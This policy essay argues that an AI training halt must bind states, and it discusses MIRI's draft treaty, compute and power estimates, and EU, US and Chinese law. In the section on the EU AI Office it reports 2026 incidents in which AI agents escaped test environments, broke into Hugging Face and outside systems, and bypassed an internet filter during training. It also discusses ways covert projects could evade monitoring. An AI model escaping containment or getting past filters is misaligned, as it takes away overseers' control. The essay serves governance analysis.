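# States rather than firms as the actors an AI halt must bind

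## Why a halt has to bind states

Developers train an AI model such as the one behind ChatGPT by running a learning algorithm over a vast body of text and other data, often for months, on thousands of specialised chips. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, advance the frontier, the capability of the best models at a given date. Many of these companies have announced that they want to build AI that beats people at every cognitive task, which researchers call superintelligence.

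Some people in the field expect that superintelligence, if anyone builds it soon, will escape human control and quite possibly cause human extinction. In late 2025, tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and others signed a statement calling for a prohibition on its development until scientists broadly agree that it is safe to proceed. Such a prohibition would require a halt, meaning an enforced stop to training AI systems more capable than those that exist when the halt begins. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a full treaty for one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers think the present race will probably end in disaster. Many of the published estimates about halts come from MIRI, which wants a halt and would like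 it to be workable, so it helps to check its numbers against independent estimates where possible.

Companies do nearly all frontier training today, which makes them look like the obvious thing to stop. The case for worrying more about states goes like this:

1. A halt fails if any developer, anywhere, keeps training for long enough to pass the frontier.
2. A firm has a location, assets and staff, and its government can reach all three.
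3. No authority stands above governments that could reach them in the same way.
4. A government can run an AI program itself, hide one, or shelter people who run one.
5. So the actors that a halt has to bind by agreement are states.

### How well the premises hold

A rule rarely fails because one outsider ignores it. A country that bans a pesticide gets cleaner rivers whatever its neighbours do. But people who fear superintelligence think a country that halts AI alone gains very little, because a system built abroad endangers its citizens just the same. MIRI warns that a partial halt could even make things worse, since careful developers would stop while reckless ones continued.

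We can only guess how long a lone halt would last. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States stopped on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They think a halt by the United States and China without enforcement elsewhere would hold until the next-closest developer caught up, probably in a couple of years. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries, one of which halts while the other continues. The follower starts six months behind and advances through its own research and by borrowing what the leader has already worked out. Borrowing closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month and at first supplies 81% of the follower's progress. Once the leader stops, there is less and less to borrow, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up. Gan took both the six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up time from a published scenario and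 fitted the model to them, so neither is a measurement. Even a year is short compared with the decades that Scher and colleagues have in mind.

A government can generally use the law to compel firms in its jurisdiction. OpenAI, for example, has offices in San Francisco, bank accounts, electricity contracts, and employees who want to avoid prison. The draft treaty relies on this power, requiring each party to prevent banned research by any entity in its jurisdiction and to have a domestic agency that can punish it. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) sorts potential violators of a research ban into secret state projects, established companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and rogue academics with few resources. He describes the companies as generally law-abiding. He guesses informally that criminal penalties would cut the effort going into frontier research to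 between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

Firms can operate across borders. Scher and colleagues give the case of a company in one country that hires an engineer in a second to operate chips in a third. Each of the three governments controls one part of the arrangement, and any of them could break it up. A company might also move everything to a state that has not joined the agreement. The new host would then have the control that the old government lost, so the firm would still be within reach of a state, and the other states would have to persuade that one to act. An armed group on territory that no government controls would be an exception, though whether it matters depends on how many chips it would need. Whether governments will use their power over firms is a separate question, and the best evidence on it is the laws they have passed so far, which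 are discussed next.

A court can freeze a company's accounts, but no court can do that to China or the United States against its will. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines a treaty between the NATO countries and China. He thinks the great powers would be held to it mainly by the damage that breaking it would do to their reputation, along with some minor material pressure. They could also leave. None of the eight or so treaties he surveys sets out conditions for ending the whole agreement, but most include a procedure for a state to withdraw. International law adds a narrow right to withdraw after a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke finds it hard to predict what would count as one, but he thinks a likely case is a state outside the treaty getting a realistic chance to build better AI than the members have.

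The premise that there is no authority above governments needs two qualifications. First, the United Nations Security Council can order sanctions or force against most states, though any of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto such an order. A coalition that included both countries could also put heavy pressure on a small state. MIRI's plan escalates from sanctions to cyberattacks to seizing or disabling hardware. The premise is therefore fully true of a few powers and only partly true of other states. Second, some researchers want the parties to hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any one of them could shut down the rest by withholding its key. That would amount to an authority above states, enforced through hardware. Finke hopes for such a system but does not rely on it in planning.

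That leaves what a government can do, and here "run", "hide" and "shelter" deserve separate treatment.

Running a program openly takes money and the inputs described below. Hiding one in breach of an agreement is harder, and nobody has shown that it has happened. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist yet, but they still name covert programs as one of two main threats to their treaty, the other being countries that stay out. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, likewise take well-resourced states to be the main adversary, partly because they expect governments to be deeply involved in big AI projects in the future. Sheltering a lab is easier than running a program, because a government only has to decline to police it. MIRI worries that treaty members might also take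 advantage of this by quietly moving their research to a country that nobody monitors.

A covert AI program too slow to keep pace with open projects can still catch up eventually if those projects halt. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a US–China deal called Plan A, under which both countries would continue developing AI for some years in full view of each other before pausing. Rodriguez and Cox, in a podcast summary, give the plan's reasoning that a secret project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. That is reasonable while the open projects are advancing, but during a halt the frontier stands still. In Gan's model, catching up also gets faster during the pause because the stock of chips keeps growing while both sides comply. The time a follower would need to reach the frozen frontier drops from 12 months at the start of the pause to under six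 after two years. In his worked example, an agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs after 18.9 months, though cheaper monitoring would extend that.

The claims about firms and about the missing world authority are largely matters of fact. The claim about what governments can do needs to be tested country by country, as it is in the sections on the United States and China, the Gulf monarchies and others. The history of nuclear and biological weapons is the best evidence on how many states would use that ability.

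The case for binding states by agreement also assumes that more than one state matters, which is why people argue about how many do. Scher and Thiergart point out that if the United States kept its lead, through strong export controls on chips and very good security around its models, American regulation of American companies might be enough without an agreement, at least for a while.

### Three different numbers

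People who ask how many states matter usually have one of three quantities in mind, and these do not move together.

Three groups of states matter to a halt. The first is capable states, which have, or could soon get, the chips, researchers and electricity to train a model beyond the frontier at which the halt began. The second is states willing to break the halt. The third is states whose cooperation is needed to enforce it, whether or not they could or would train anything themselves.

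A state's willingness to build superintelligence depends heavily on what its government believes. A government convinced that superintelligence would kill its own citizens has no reason to build it, however many chips it owns. On the companion site to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the page *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* identifies the most likely violators as governments that see a domestic superintelligence as a strategic asset. Willingness also depends on circumstances. Gan finds that two countries can both gain from a pause while each still has an incentive to advance in secret, and that they will cooperate only if the cost of detecting cheating is no greater than the value of cooperation to either of them. Racing is also a stable outcome in his model. An election or an alarming intelligence report can change a government's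 mind in a week, whereas the fastest buildout of a frontier data center that Finke could cite took about four months. That is a good reason to plan a halt around what states can do, without relying on their being unwilling to do it.

Enforcement needs a different set of states again, including the supplier states, whose firms make something AI chips require. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest chip patterns. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all AI processors, and South Korean firms make much of the high-bandwidth memory. Even if the Netherlands never trained a large model, it could still wreck a halt by letting ASML sell machines to the wrong customer.

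Arguments about a halt become unproductive when they confuse the number of states it must cover with the number that must sign it. Scher and colleagues write that an effective halt must extend to all countries, while MIRI, answering critics, writes that "partial adoption is not a deal-breaker." These claims are compatible because a halt has to cover every capable state, but it can cover some of them without their signature by keeping chips away from them. Finke's imagined treaty between NATO and China shows how easy it would be to choose the wrong signatories. NATO and China is a natural list of important countries, but it includes Albania and Iceland and leaves out Taiwan and South Korea.

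Scher and Thiergart note that export controls concentrate AI chips in fewer places, which reduces the number of governments whose participation is crucial for monitoring. Fewer states can then break a halt, but the halt depends more on a handful of suppliers, each of which has to keep refusing to sell.

### Chips, researchers and electricity

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists data, algorithms and computing power as the technical inputs to AI, with skilled people needed for all of them. Data and algorithms are hard to withhold from a determined state because anyone can copy them. Chips are physical objects, so a seller can refuse to supply them and an inspector can count them. A large number of chips in one place also needs a large building, and the chips need electricity to run.

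Restricting chips would limit large training runs much more than it would limit algorithmic research. Scher (2026) cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations used in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3. About half of them took less computing power to develop than eight H100s provide. The H100 is an Nvidia data-center chip that costs around $30,000 and is commonly used as a unit of computing power. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and testing them at scale takes many more chips. A state with a few dozen chips could probably keep developing new algorithms but would have trouble telling which ones work at scale.

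For researchers, Scher and colleagues offer several figures that differ by orders of magnitude, according to whom one counts:

- about 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies;
- probably some hundreds who are critical to frontier development;
- about 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences;
- around a million employees at the relevant hardware companies, and perhaps tens of millions of people with basic technical knowledge of AI.

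The 5,000 figure comes from adding up the names credited on six models: 470 for OpenAI's GPT-5, 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, 559 for Llama 3, 199 for DeepSeek-V3, 177 for Qwen3 and 168 for Kimi K2. The total of 2,708 was rounded up generously to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI that publish no comparable lists. The "hundreds" figure is much less well supported. It reflects a common belief, and the only support cited is an interview in which David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI lab, put the number of people he would trust with a giant computing budget at under 150. In his 2026 paper, Scher settles on thousands or tens of thousands as the relevant population.

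All of these are world totals, which help a treaty body work out how many people to monitor. A government that wants to break a halt needs to know how many people it would have to employ, and the credits lists are more helpful for that. The three Chinese teams on the list, behind DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2, each credited fewer than 200 people. Credits are an imperfect measure, since companies differ in whom they include and an outside team builds on what others have published, but they suggest that a state could get close to the frontier with a couple of hundred good people, which is few enough to hire. MIRI similarly warns that even a few researchers who moved to a non-party could give that state's program a disproportionate boost.

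The need for human researchers may not last. Scher expects AI systems to do a large share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any treaty comes into force. Copying software is much easier than recruiting a research team, so a lack of researchers would then no longer hold back a state that had chips and a good enough model.

Power needs rarely stop a state from training a model, but they make it harder to train one unnoticed. An AI chip, with its share of the equipment around it, draws about as much power as an average American home, and a data center with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much as a small city. Such a data center needs transmission lines and gives off heat around the clock, and satellites can see it. The companion site to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* discusses hiding a data center inside a mountain. The Cheyenne Mountain bunker in Colorado has diesel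 generators that could probably power about 10,000 advanced chips. Running them continuously would take roughly one tanker of diesel a day, and 200,000 chips would take 20. According to the companion site, states can find every relevant data center so long as a cutting-edge model takes more than 100,000 chips to train.

### From FLOP to megawatts

The argument depends mostly on that "so long as", and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose that an H100 performs at most 10¹⁵ operations per second, that a training run gets 40% of this in practice, that each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts including cooling and networking, and that the run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. One chip then contributes 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million, or about 3.5×10²¹ FLOP, and dividing the size of the run by that number gives the number of chips needed.

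| Size of the run (FLOP) | H100s needed for 100 days | Power | Price of the chips at $30,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.4 MW | $9 million |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 4 MW | $87 million |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 40 MW | $870 million |
| 5×10²⁶ | 145,000 | 200 MW | $4.3 billion |

The smallest run in the table is at the threshold above which the MIRI draft would ban training outright. The largest corresponds to Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, lists Grok 4's training run as the largest known.

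Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 consumed 246 million H100-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, which gives a check on the table's bottom row. Over 100 days, that comes to about 100,000 chips and an average draw of 130 MW. Epoch's power per chip, about 1.3 kilowatts, nearly agrees with the table's. Epoch roughly doubles the chip's 700 watts to cover other hardware, adds a fifth for cooling and power conversion, and takes three quarters of the total because chips seldom run at full power. Most of the gap between the chip counts comes from utilisation, since Epoch's figures imply that xAI got about 56% of the theoretical speed and the table assumes 40%. Epoch relies on vague public statements by xAI. A range of 100,000 to 145,000 chips seems fair.

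These figures cover one successful run. A real program would need more chips, because it also has to run experiments beforehand. But a government in no hurry could do the largest run in the table over a year instead of 100 days, using about 40,000 chips and 55 MW. Scher and Thiergart also expect cheats to link many modest sites over a network, and mention 5,000 chips as a size that might need monitoring. The Grok 4 run would fit into 29 such sites, with some loss of efficiency, and each would draw 7 MW, much less than a small city.

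A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs very little equipment to hide. By the diesel ratio above, 290 chips inside a mountain would need about one tanker of fuel a month. The chips cost less than many government office blocks, and a well-funded armed group could afford them too, so the exception for groups beyond any government's control starts to matter at this scale. At 5×10²⁶ FLOP the exception no longer applies, because a buyer needs several billion dollars and hundreds of thousands of chips, which only a few suppliers can provide.

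Training runs at the low end can produce capable models. DeepSeek-R1, which was close to the frontier when it came out in early 2025, took about 4×10²⁴ FLOP by the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, or about 1,200 chips and 1.6 MW in the table's terms. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do around 70 runs the size of GPT-4's in the time that the original took. A site one seventieth as big could therefore repeat the training run of the world's best model in 2023.

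According to Epoch, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued for a year after Grok 4, the largest training runs of mid-2026 used about 2.5×10²⁷ FLOP, which would require about 720,000 H100s and a gigawatt of power. Developers have published too little to confirm this.

The number of states that could break a halt depends on the size of the training run. Almost any state that can get a few hundred chips and a competent team could train past 10²⁴ FLOP, but very few could match the largest runs of 2026. The threshold that matters for safety lies somewhere between, at whatever size of run would produce a model more capable than the best ones at the start of the halt. That threshold falls every year that people keep finding ways to train with less compute.

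## What laws can and cannot make AI companies do

A government that wanted to stop the largest training runs would have to deal with very few companies. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the number at five to ten worldwide, because no university, start-up or open-source group can raise enough money for such a run. Under the regulation he sketches, companies would at first notify the government of planned runs, later submit risk assessments, and eventually need approval in advance, as they already do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. Officials would halt runs that broke the rules, and a company that refused oversight could not build up a large stock of chips.

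A government would need something like Belfield's last stage to carry out its side of a halt, and the main laws on frontier AI fall well short of that.

| Law | Who has to obey | What officials can do | Can they stop a training run? | Does it bind the government? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are | Demand documents, evaluate the model, require safeguards, take it off the market, fine the company | Not expressly | Yes for civilian AI, no for military and national security uses |
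| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP | Collect safety plans and incident reports, seek penalties in court | No | Not the federal government |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers of frontier models | Much the same as in California | No | Not the federal government |
| China's Interim Measures on generative AI services | Companies that offer generative AI to the public in China | Require security assessments, suspend a service | No | Not for work that stays in-house |

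### The European Union

The EU has the strongest of these laws. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, mostly through a unit called the AI Office. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three increasingly strong powers. The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary, and require the company to act. Under this third power, according to the Commission's *Article 93* page, a company may have to comply with its existing obligations, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model, but the page does not list stopping a training run.

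EU law may still offer two routes to a pause in training. First, if an evaluation raises serious concern about a risk to the whole EU, the Commission can ask for "mitigation measures", which might include a pause, though nobody has yet tried this. Second, the Commission could make a pause binding, but only if the company offered one during talks with the AI Office.

Ignoring a demand can cost a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The same ceiling applies to withholding documents, though Christoph puts it at 1%. He estimates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company, about twice the price of the chips for the largest known training run. A company with billions from investors but no sales would risk only €15 million, about 2% of the cost of the chips for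 a 10²⁶ FLOP training run.

A bigger obstacle to using the Act for a halt is that it generally doesn't apply until a company puts a model on the market or into service. Article 2, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 2 Scope*, excludes research, development (including training) and testing before that point, except for tests in real-world conditions. Companies that sell models in the EU do have some duties before release, because they must assess and reduce the gravest risks across a model's whole life. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the companies that have also signed a Code of Practice, though Meta has not. Signatories promise to proceed with development only if they themselves determine that the risks of their own models are acceptable.

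A company might also train a model beyond the frontier and never sell it, using it only to design the next one. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, calls it an open question whether the Act would cover this, but thinks the answer is mostly yes, since the Act covers systems that a company supplies "for own use in the Union". The Act exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, but Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly, by comparison with the EU's chemicals law. That law treats laboratory work in controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year as scientific research, and scaling up production as product development. By the same standard, a small model that researchers train to study how AI goes wrong would be exempt, but a large one built to speed up a company's own AI development would not.

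Pistillo's reading would help control what companies do with a finished model, but it would not stop them from training one, because even he thinks the Act does not cover development before first use. The words "in the Union" could also exempt a company whose staff use the model only in California, unless its output reaches Europe.

The AI Office has been quick to use the powers it has. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one batch, sent to more than 30 companies, concerned copyright and summaries of training data. A harder case followed accidents that summer, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models got into the systems of three outside organisations during tests. *‘AI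 must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

Lawyers object that the Act does not cover testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* concedes that the Commission will not apply the rules during the test phase, but argues that they do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* expected formal proceedings around the turn of the year and thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks. Even if the Commission wins on the official's argument, its authority would begin only when a model escapes, and anyone who fears superintelligence would want someone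 to step in much earlier.

Enforcement will probably be slow as well. Christoph notes that the AI Office's team for the riskiest models is small, and that a report by Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030. He compares the Act with the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law taking effect, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year.

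The Act binds governments to some extent. Its definition of a provider includes public authorities, so a ministry that builds a chatbot for its citizens has to follow the rules. But Article 2 excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, "regardless of the type of entity" using them. The Act therefore doesn't cover a system that a company builds for a defence ministry, unless the system is also put to civilian use. According to Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception*, negotiators added the exclusion in the final stages of the talks, and existing EU case law may narrow it. The recital justifies the exclusion on the grounds that national security is the sole responsibility of the member states and that public international law is the "more appropriate legal framework" for military AI. European legislators thus made the same division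 that the case for binding states relies on, with domestic law for companies and agreements for governments.

### American states and China

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026, and its heaviest duties fall on developers whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. Pistillo points out that these large developers must assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their own frontier models, whereas the EU's AI Act does not expressly mention internal use. Large developers must also publish a safety plan and report serious incidents to the state. Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million, about the price of 33 H100 chips. New York's RAISE Act is similar, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

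The US Constitution bars states from regulating the federal government's operations, so neither of these laws, nor Illinois's SB 315, another state measure on frontier AI, could apply to a model that the Pentagon trained for itself.

China's 2023 Interim Measures cover companies that offer AI-generated text, images or other content to the public in China, and expressly exclude companies and research institutes that develop the technology without offering it to the public. Providers must use lawfully sourced training data, and those whose services could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment. A company that trained a model far beyond the frontier and kept it in-house would not break these rules.

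The Chinese government hardly needs the Interim Measures to stop a company, though, and could presumably shut down a training run without them. In November 2020, regulators halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group, a payments company and one of the country's most valuable businesses, two days before trading was due to begin.

### The pauses of 2026 and the White House accord

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026, though no authority ordered them to. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

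A broader stop followed in September, when an OpenAI agent got past an internet filter during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reports that the company then announced a pause in all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026). The Associated Press instead connects the pause to earlier incidents, and reports that OpenAI promised to resume only when it is confident that it has additional safeguards in place (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, September 2026).

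These pauses are good evidence that a company can stop a run, keep its staff and carry on later, so a legal order to stop would be possible to obey. They are much weaker evidence that companies would keep to a halt voluntarily. The summer pauses lasted weeks and covered particular kinds of training, each company decided for itself when it was safe to go on, and no pause obliged a rival to stop. Anthropic had already dropped its pledge to pause when it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). Under the new policy it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. That is understandable for a company in a race, but it makes a voluntary pause least likely when the race is closest.

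On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign. The one-page accord describes four layers of control: safeguards inside the company, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and a committee of the board. None of the four involves stopping a training run. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither creates a common auditor nor prescribes a testing method.

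The accord is not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories wrote that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the committee that screens foreign investment in the United States writes that he would have struck both words from any agreement he negotiated, because a company cannot breach a statement of belief. The word "will" appears only where the companies promise to meet regularly and work on standards.

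### Governments that refuse

The United States is the most important example of a government that could regulate its AI companies but mostly chooses not to. In September 2024 Belfield described an American system in which developers had to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and share the results of safety tests. President Biden had imposed these requirements by executive order, and Trump revoked the order four months later, on his first day back in office. Trump has also accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expects the EU's proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic to add to the tension. A European regulator that acts against American AI companies may therefore face opposition from the American government as well as from the companies.

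One defence of the premise is that it concerns what governments are able to do. Biden's order rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, so a president can impose duties on AI companies without waiting for Congress. A president who came to believe that superintelligence would kill everyone could use the same law within days and would probably test its limits. If a government keeps refusing to act, it is the obstacle to a halt, and other states would have to persuade or pressure it, as one would expect if states are the actors a halt must bind.

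This reply is fair, but it leaves out how long it takes to turn a decision into enforceable law. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and the Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until two years later. That is twice the catch-up time in Gan's model, so a government that signed a halt and then spent two years drafting legislation could lose its lead in AI before its agency opened. Governments that want the option of a halt would be better off passing the law beforehand.

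### Companies that leave or work for the state

A company that dislikes its government can move abroad, and parts of an AI company move easily. The finished model is a file, and a few hundred researchers can travel on one plane. The data centre has to stay behind, and a government that controls chip exports can stop the company from taking its chips.

Moving also does not always put a company out of reach of the law. The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that sells its model in the EU, even one based in Singapore or Texas. Home governments may also try to keep control over companies that leave. After Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, moved to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta, China's commerce ministry opened a review of the deal. Still, a company that wanted to build superintelligence might give up its European customers if a new host country offered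 it chips, power and protection, and other states would then have to persuade the host government to cooperate.

A company can also stay in its home country and work for its government. Under the AI Act's exclusion, a European defence ministry could hire a company to train a military model, and the Commission would have no say. Domestic law could stop such a program only if the government chose to apply it to its own contractor. Outsiders who wanted to police the company would have to persuade the state, so for the purposes of a halt such a contractor belongs with state-backed programs.

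### Drug cartels

Armed groups are the most awkward case because they answer to no government. A reader of MIRI's post on covert projects asked what would stop a Latin American drug cartel from building superintelligence. Cartels have plenty of money and a record of buying unusual technology and weapons, and governments have failed to defeat them for long. The reader expected a halt to leave many chips without a legal use, and so available to cartels, and a surprising number of AI researchers to be ready to defect. Building superintelligence would also be very tempting if everyone else had stopped. The only solution the reader could see was to recognise cartels as something like states and get them to join the agreement, which the reader thought was a lot to ask.

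The MIRI team called this a non-trivial problem and disputed two of the assumptions. Under its draft treaty, owners could keep running today's models on monitored chips, so chips would still have a legal market and their owners would have less reason to sell to criminals. Few people know how to build a frontier model, and the team expects social pressure and government efforts like those against terrorist recruitment to keep most of them from joining a cartel. It also relies on a crackdown on smuggling, like those that already exist for weapons of mass destruction. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 provides a legal precedent by requiring every state to keep such weapons away from non-state groups.

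The strength of this answer depends on how many chips the cartel needs. A large cartel could afford the 1,200 or so H100s used for DeepSeek-R1, but a training run like Grok 4's takes more than 100,000. In the same post, a MIRI researcher guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring worldwide, though he stresses that nobody knows. A group that ran 10,000 of them for a year could do about 1.3×10²⁶ FLOP, a quarter of Grok 4's total. With 500,000, it could do three runs the size of Grok 4's in 100 days, but it would first have to secretly collect chips hidden all over the world.

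A cartel would probably find it harder to get people than chips. An organisation that the police are already watching would struggle to hire even a hundred specialists, about half the size of DeepSeek's team, in secret and keep them productive and quiet for a year or more. The cartel objection is strong if a few thousand chips are enough to pass the frontier, particularly if AI systems can replace most of the researchers, and fairly weak if it takes tens of thousands. A cartel's data centre would also be in some country. If that country's government could not shut it down, the practical question would be whether it let other states do so.

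### Legal power and the will to use it

Governments already control other dangerous industries much more tightly than any of these laws lets them control AI. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant, and MIRI cites this as a precedent for placing auditors inside AI companies during a halt. In its example, OpenAI becomes a business that only builds products on existing models, and auditors from the United States and China check that nobody there is still working towards superintelligence. Congress could impose the American auditors by ordinary law. The Chinese auditors would need the US government's consent to enter, so even policing a single company would depend partly on an agreement between states.

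Governments therefore have the legal power to police AI companies, above all the United States and China, where most frontier developers are. The EU can shut a model out of its market, but it has little power over a company that trains elsewhere and sells nothing in Europe. There is much less evidence that governments will use their power. In 2026 the companies stopped their own training runs, while the government with the most power over them settled for an accord it cannot enforce.

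## Which states a treaty would need

Scher and colleagues published their draft treaty in November 2025, as fifteen articles with a commentary on each. They offer its numbers as best guesses for negotiators to revise. Writing out a halt in that much detail meant deciding which governments would run it, which would only have to obey it and which would have to stop selling things, so the draft gives a fairly precise answer to which states matter.

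The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It presumes that any unauthorised development beyond its limits aims at superintelligence, so a state that broke those limits could not defend itself by saying it was building something less dangerous.

### The United States and China in charge

The United States and China would be the first members of the agreement's Executive Council. They would have to agree on every new decision, and either could veto any action by the technical body that handles daily work. Together they would pay that body's regular budget. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the limits alone, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

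*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the companion site to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes a council with 15 seats. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each hold one, and the other parties would elect states to the remaining ten for two-year terms. Most decisions would need only a majority. Every party would have one vote in a yearly conference that sets overall policy.

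The two versions differ most on inspections of suspected sites. A majority of the 15-seat council can order one. In the November draft the Council must be unanimous, so as written the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. Those are the two countries where a covert program would most worry the rest of the world. The inspected country also has a say in who the inspectors are, and no country has to accept more than 20 such visits a year.

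Scher and colleagues chose this design because a council of two can change the rules quickly, and because they expect that neither government would take an international agency's word about the other. Each would therefore run its own verification, with its own satellites and intelligence services, and the technical body would have to give both governments everything it learned. If China refused an inspection, American officials would draw their own conclusions and could retaliate or leave the treaty. That might be enough between two governments of similar strength.

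The agreement offers much less to a third country, which would accept limits it has no vote on. A Brazilian university that wanted to train a mid-sized model would need written approval from an American inspector and a Chinese one. Scher and colleagues concede that the other permanent members of the Security Council, and countries with large economies or armies, will join only if the agreement suits their interests. They let negotiators decide who else gets a seat.

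### The limits

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training run below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training run from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The government hands over code and data beforehand, inspectors approve the run, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list |
| Training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
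| More than 16 H100-equivalents in one place or one network | Allowed only at declared and monitored sites |

The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, unless the United States or China objected.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit the size of the training run. They say nobody knows what size is dangerous either. They chose 10²⁴ FLOP because they expect models trained below it with current methods not to be dangerous, and it leaves some room for those methods to improve. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed that limit. Many of them are free to download, so no treaty could stop people from using them. Their smaller limit on further training would at least stop people from improving these models much.

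Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the draft compares a cluster of that size to what a well-funded university lab has. The number 16 follows from the limits on training. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. They assume the chips use a fast, low-precision number format and run at half their maximum speed. At a more conservative 4×10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, reaching 10²⁴ would take nearly five years.

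A limit on chips gets weaker every year that research continues. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. By their figures, 16 H100s would take eight years to perform the 4×10²⁴ FLOP that went into DeepSeek-R1. After three years of such improvement, the same chips could train an equally good model in about three and a half months. A single discovery, the transformer design behind nearly all of today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, or roughly two years of ordinary progress.

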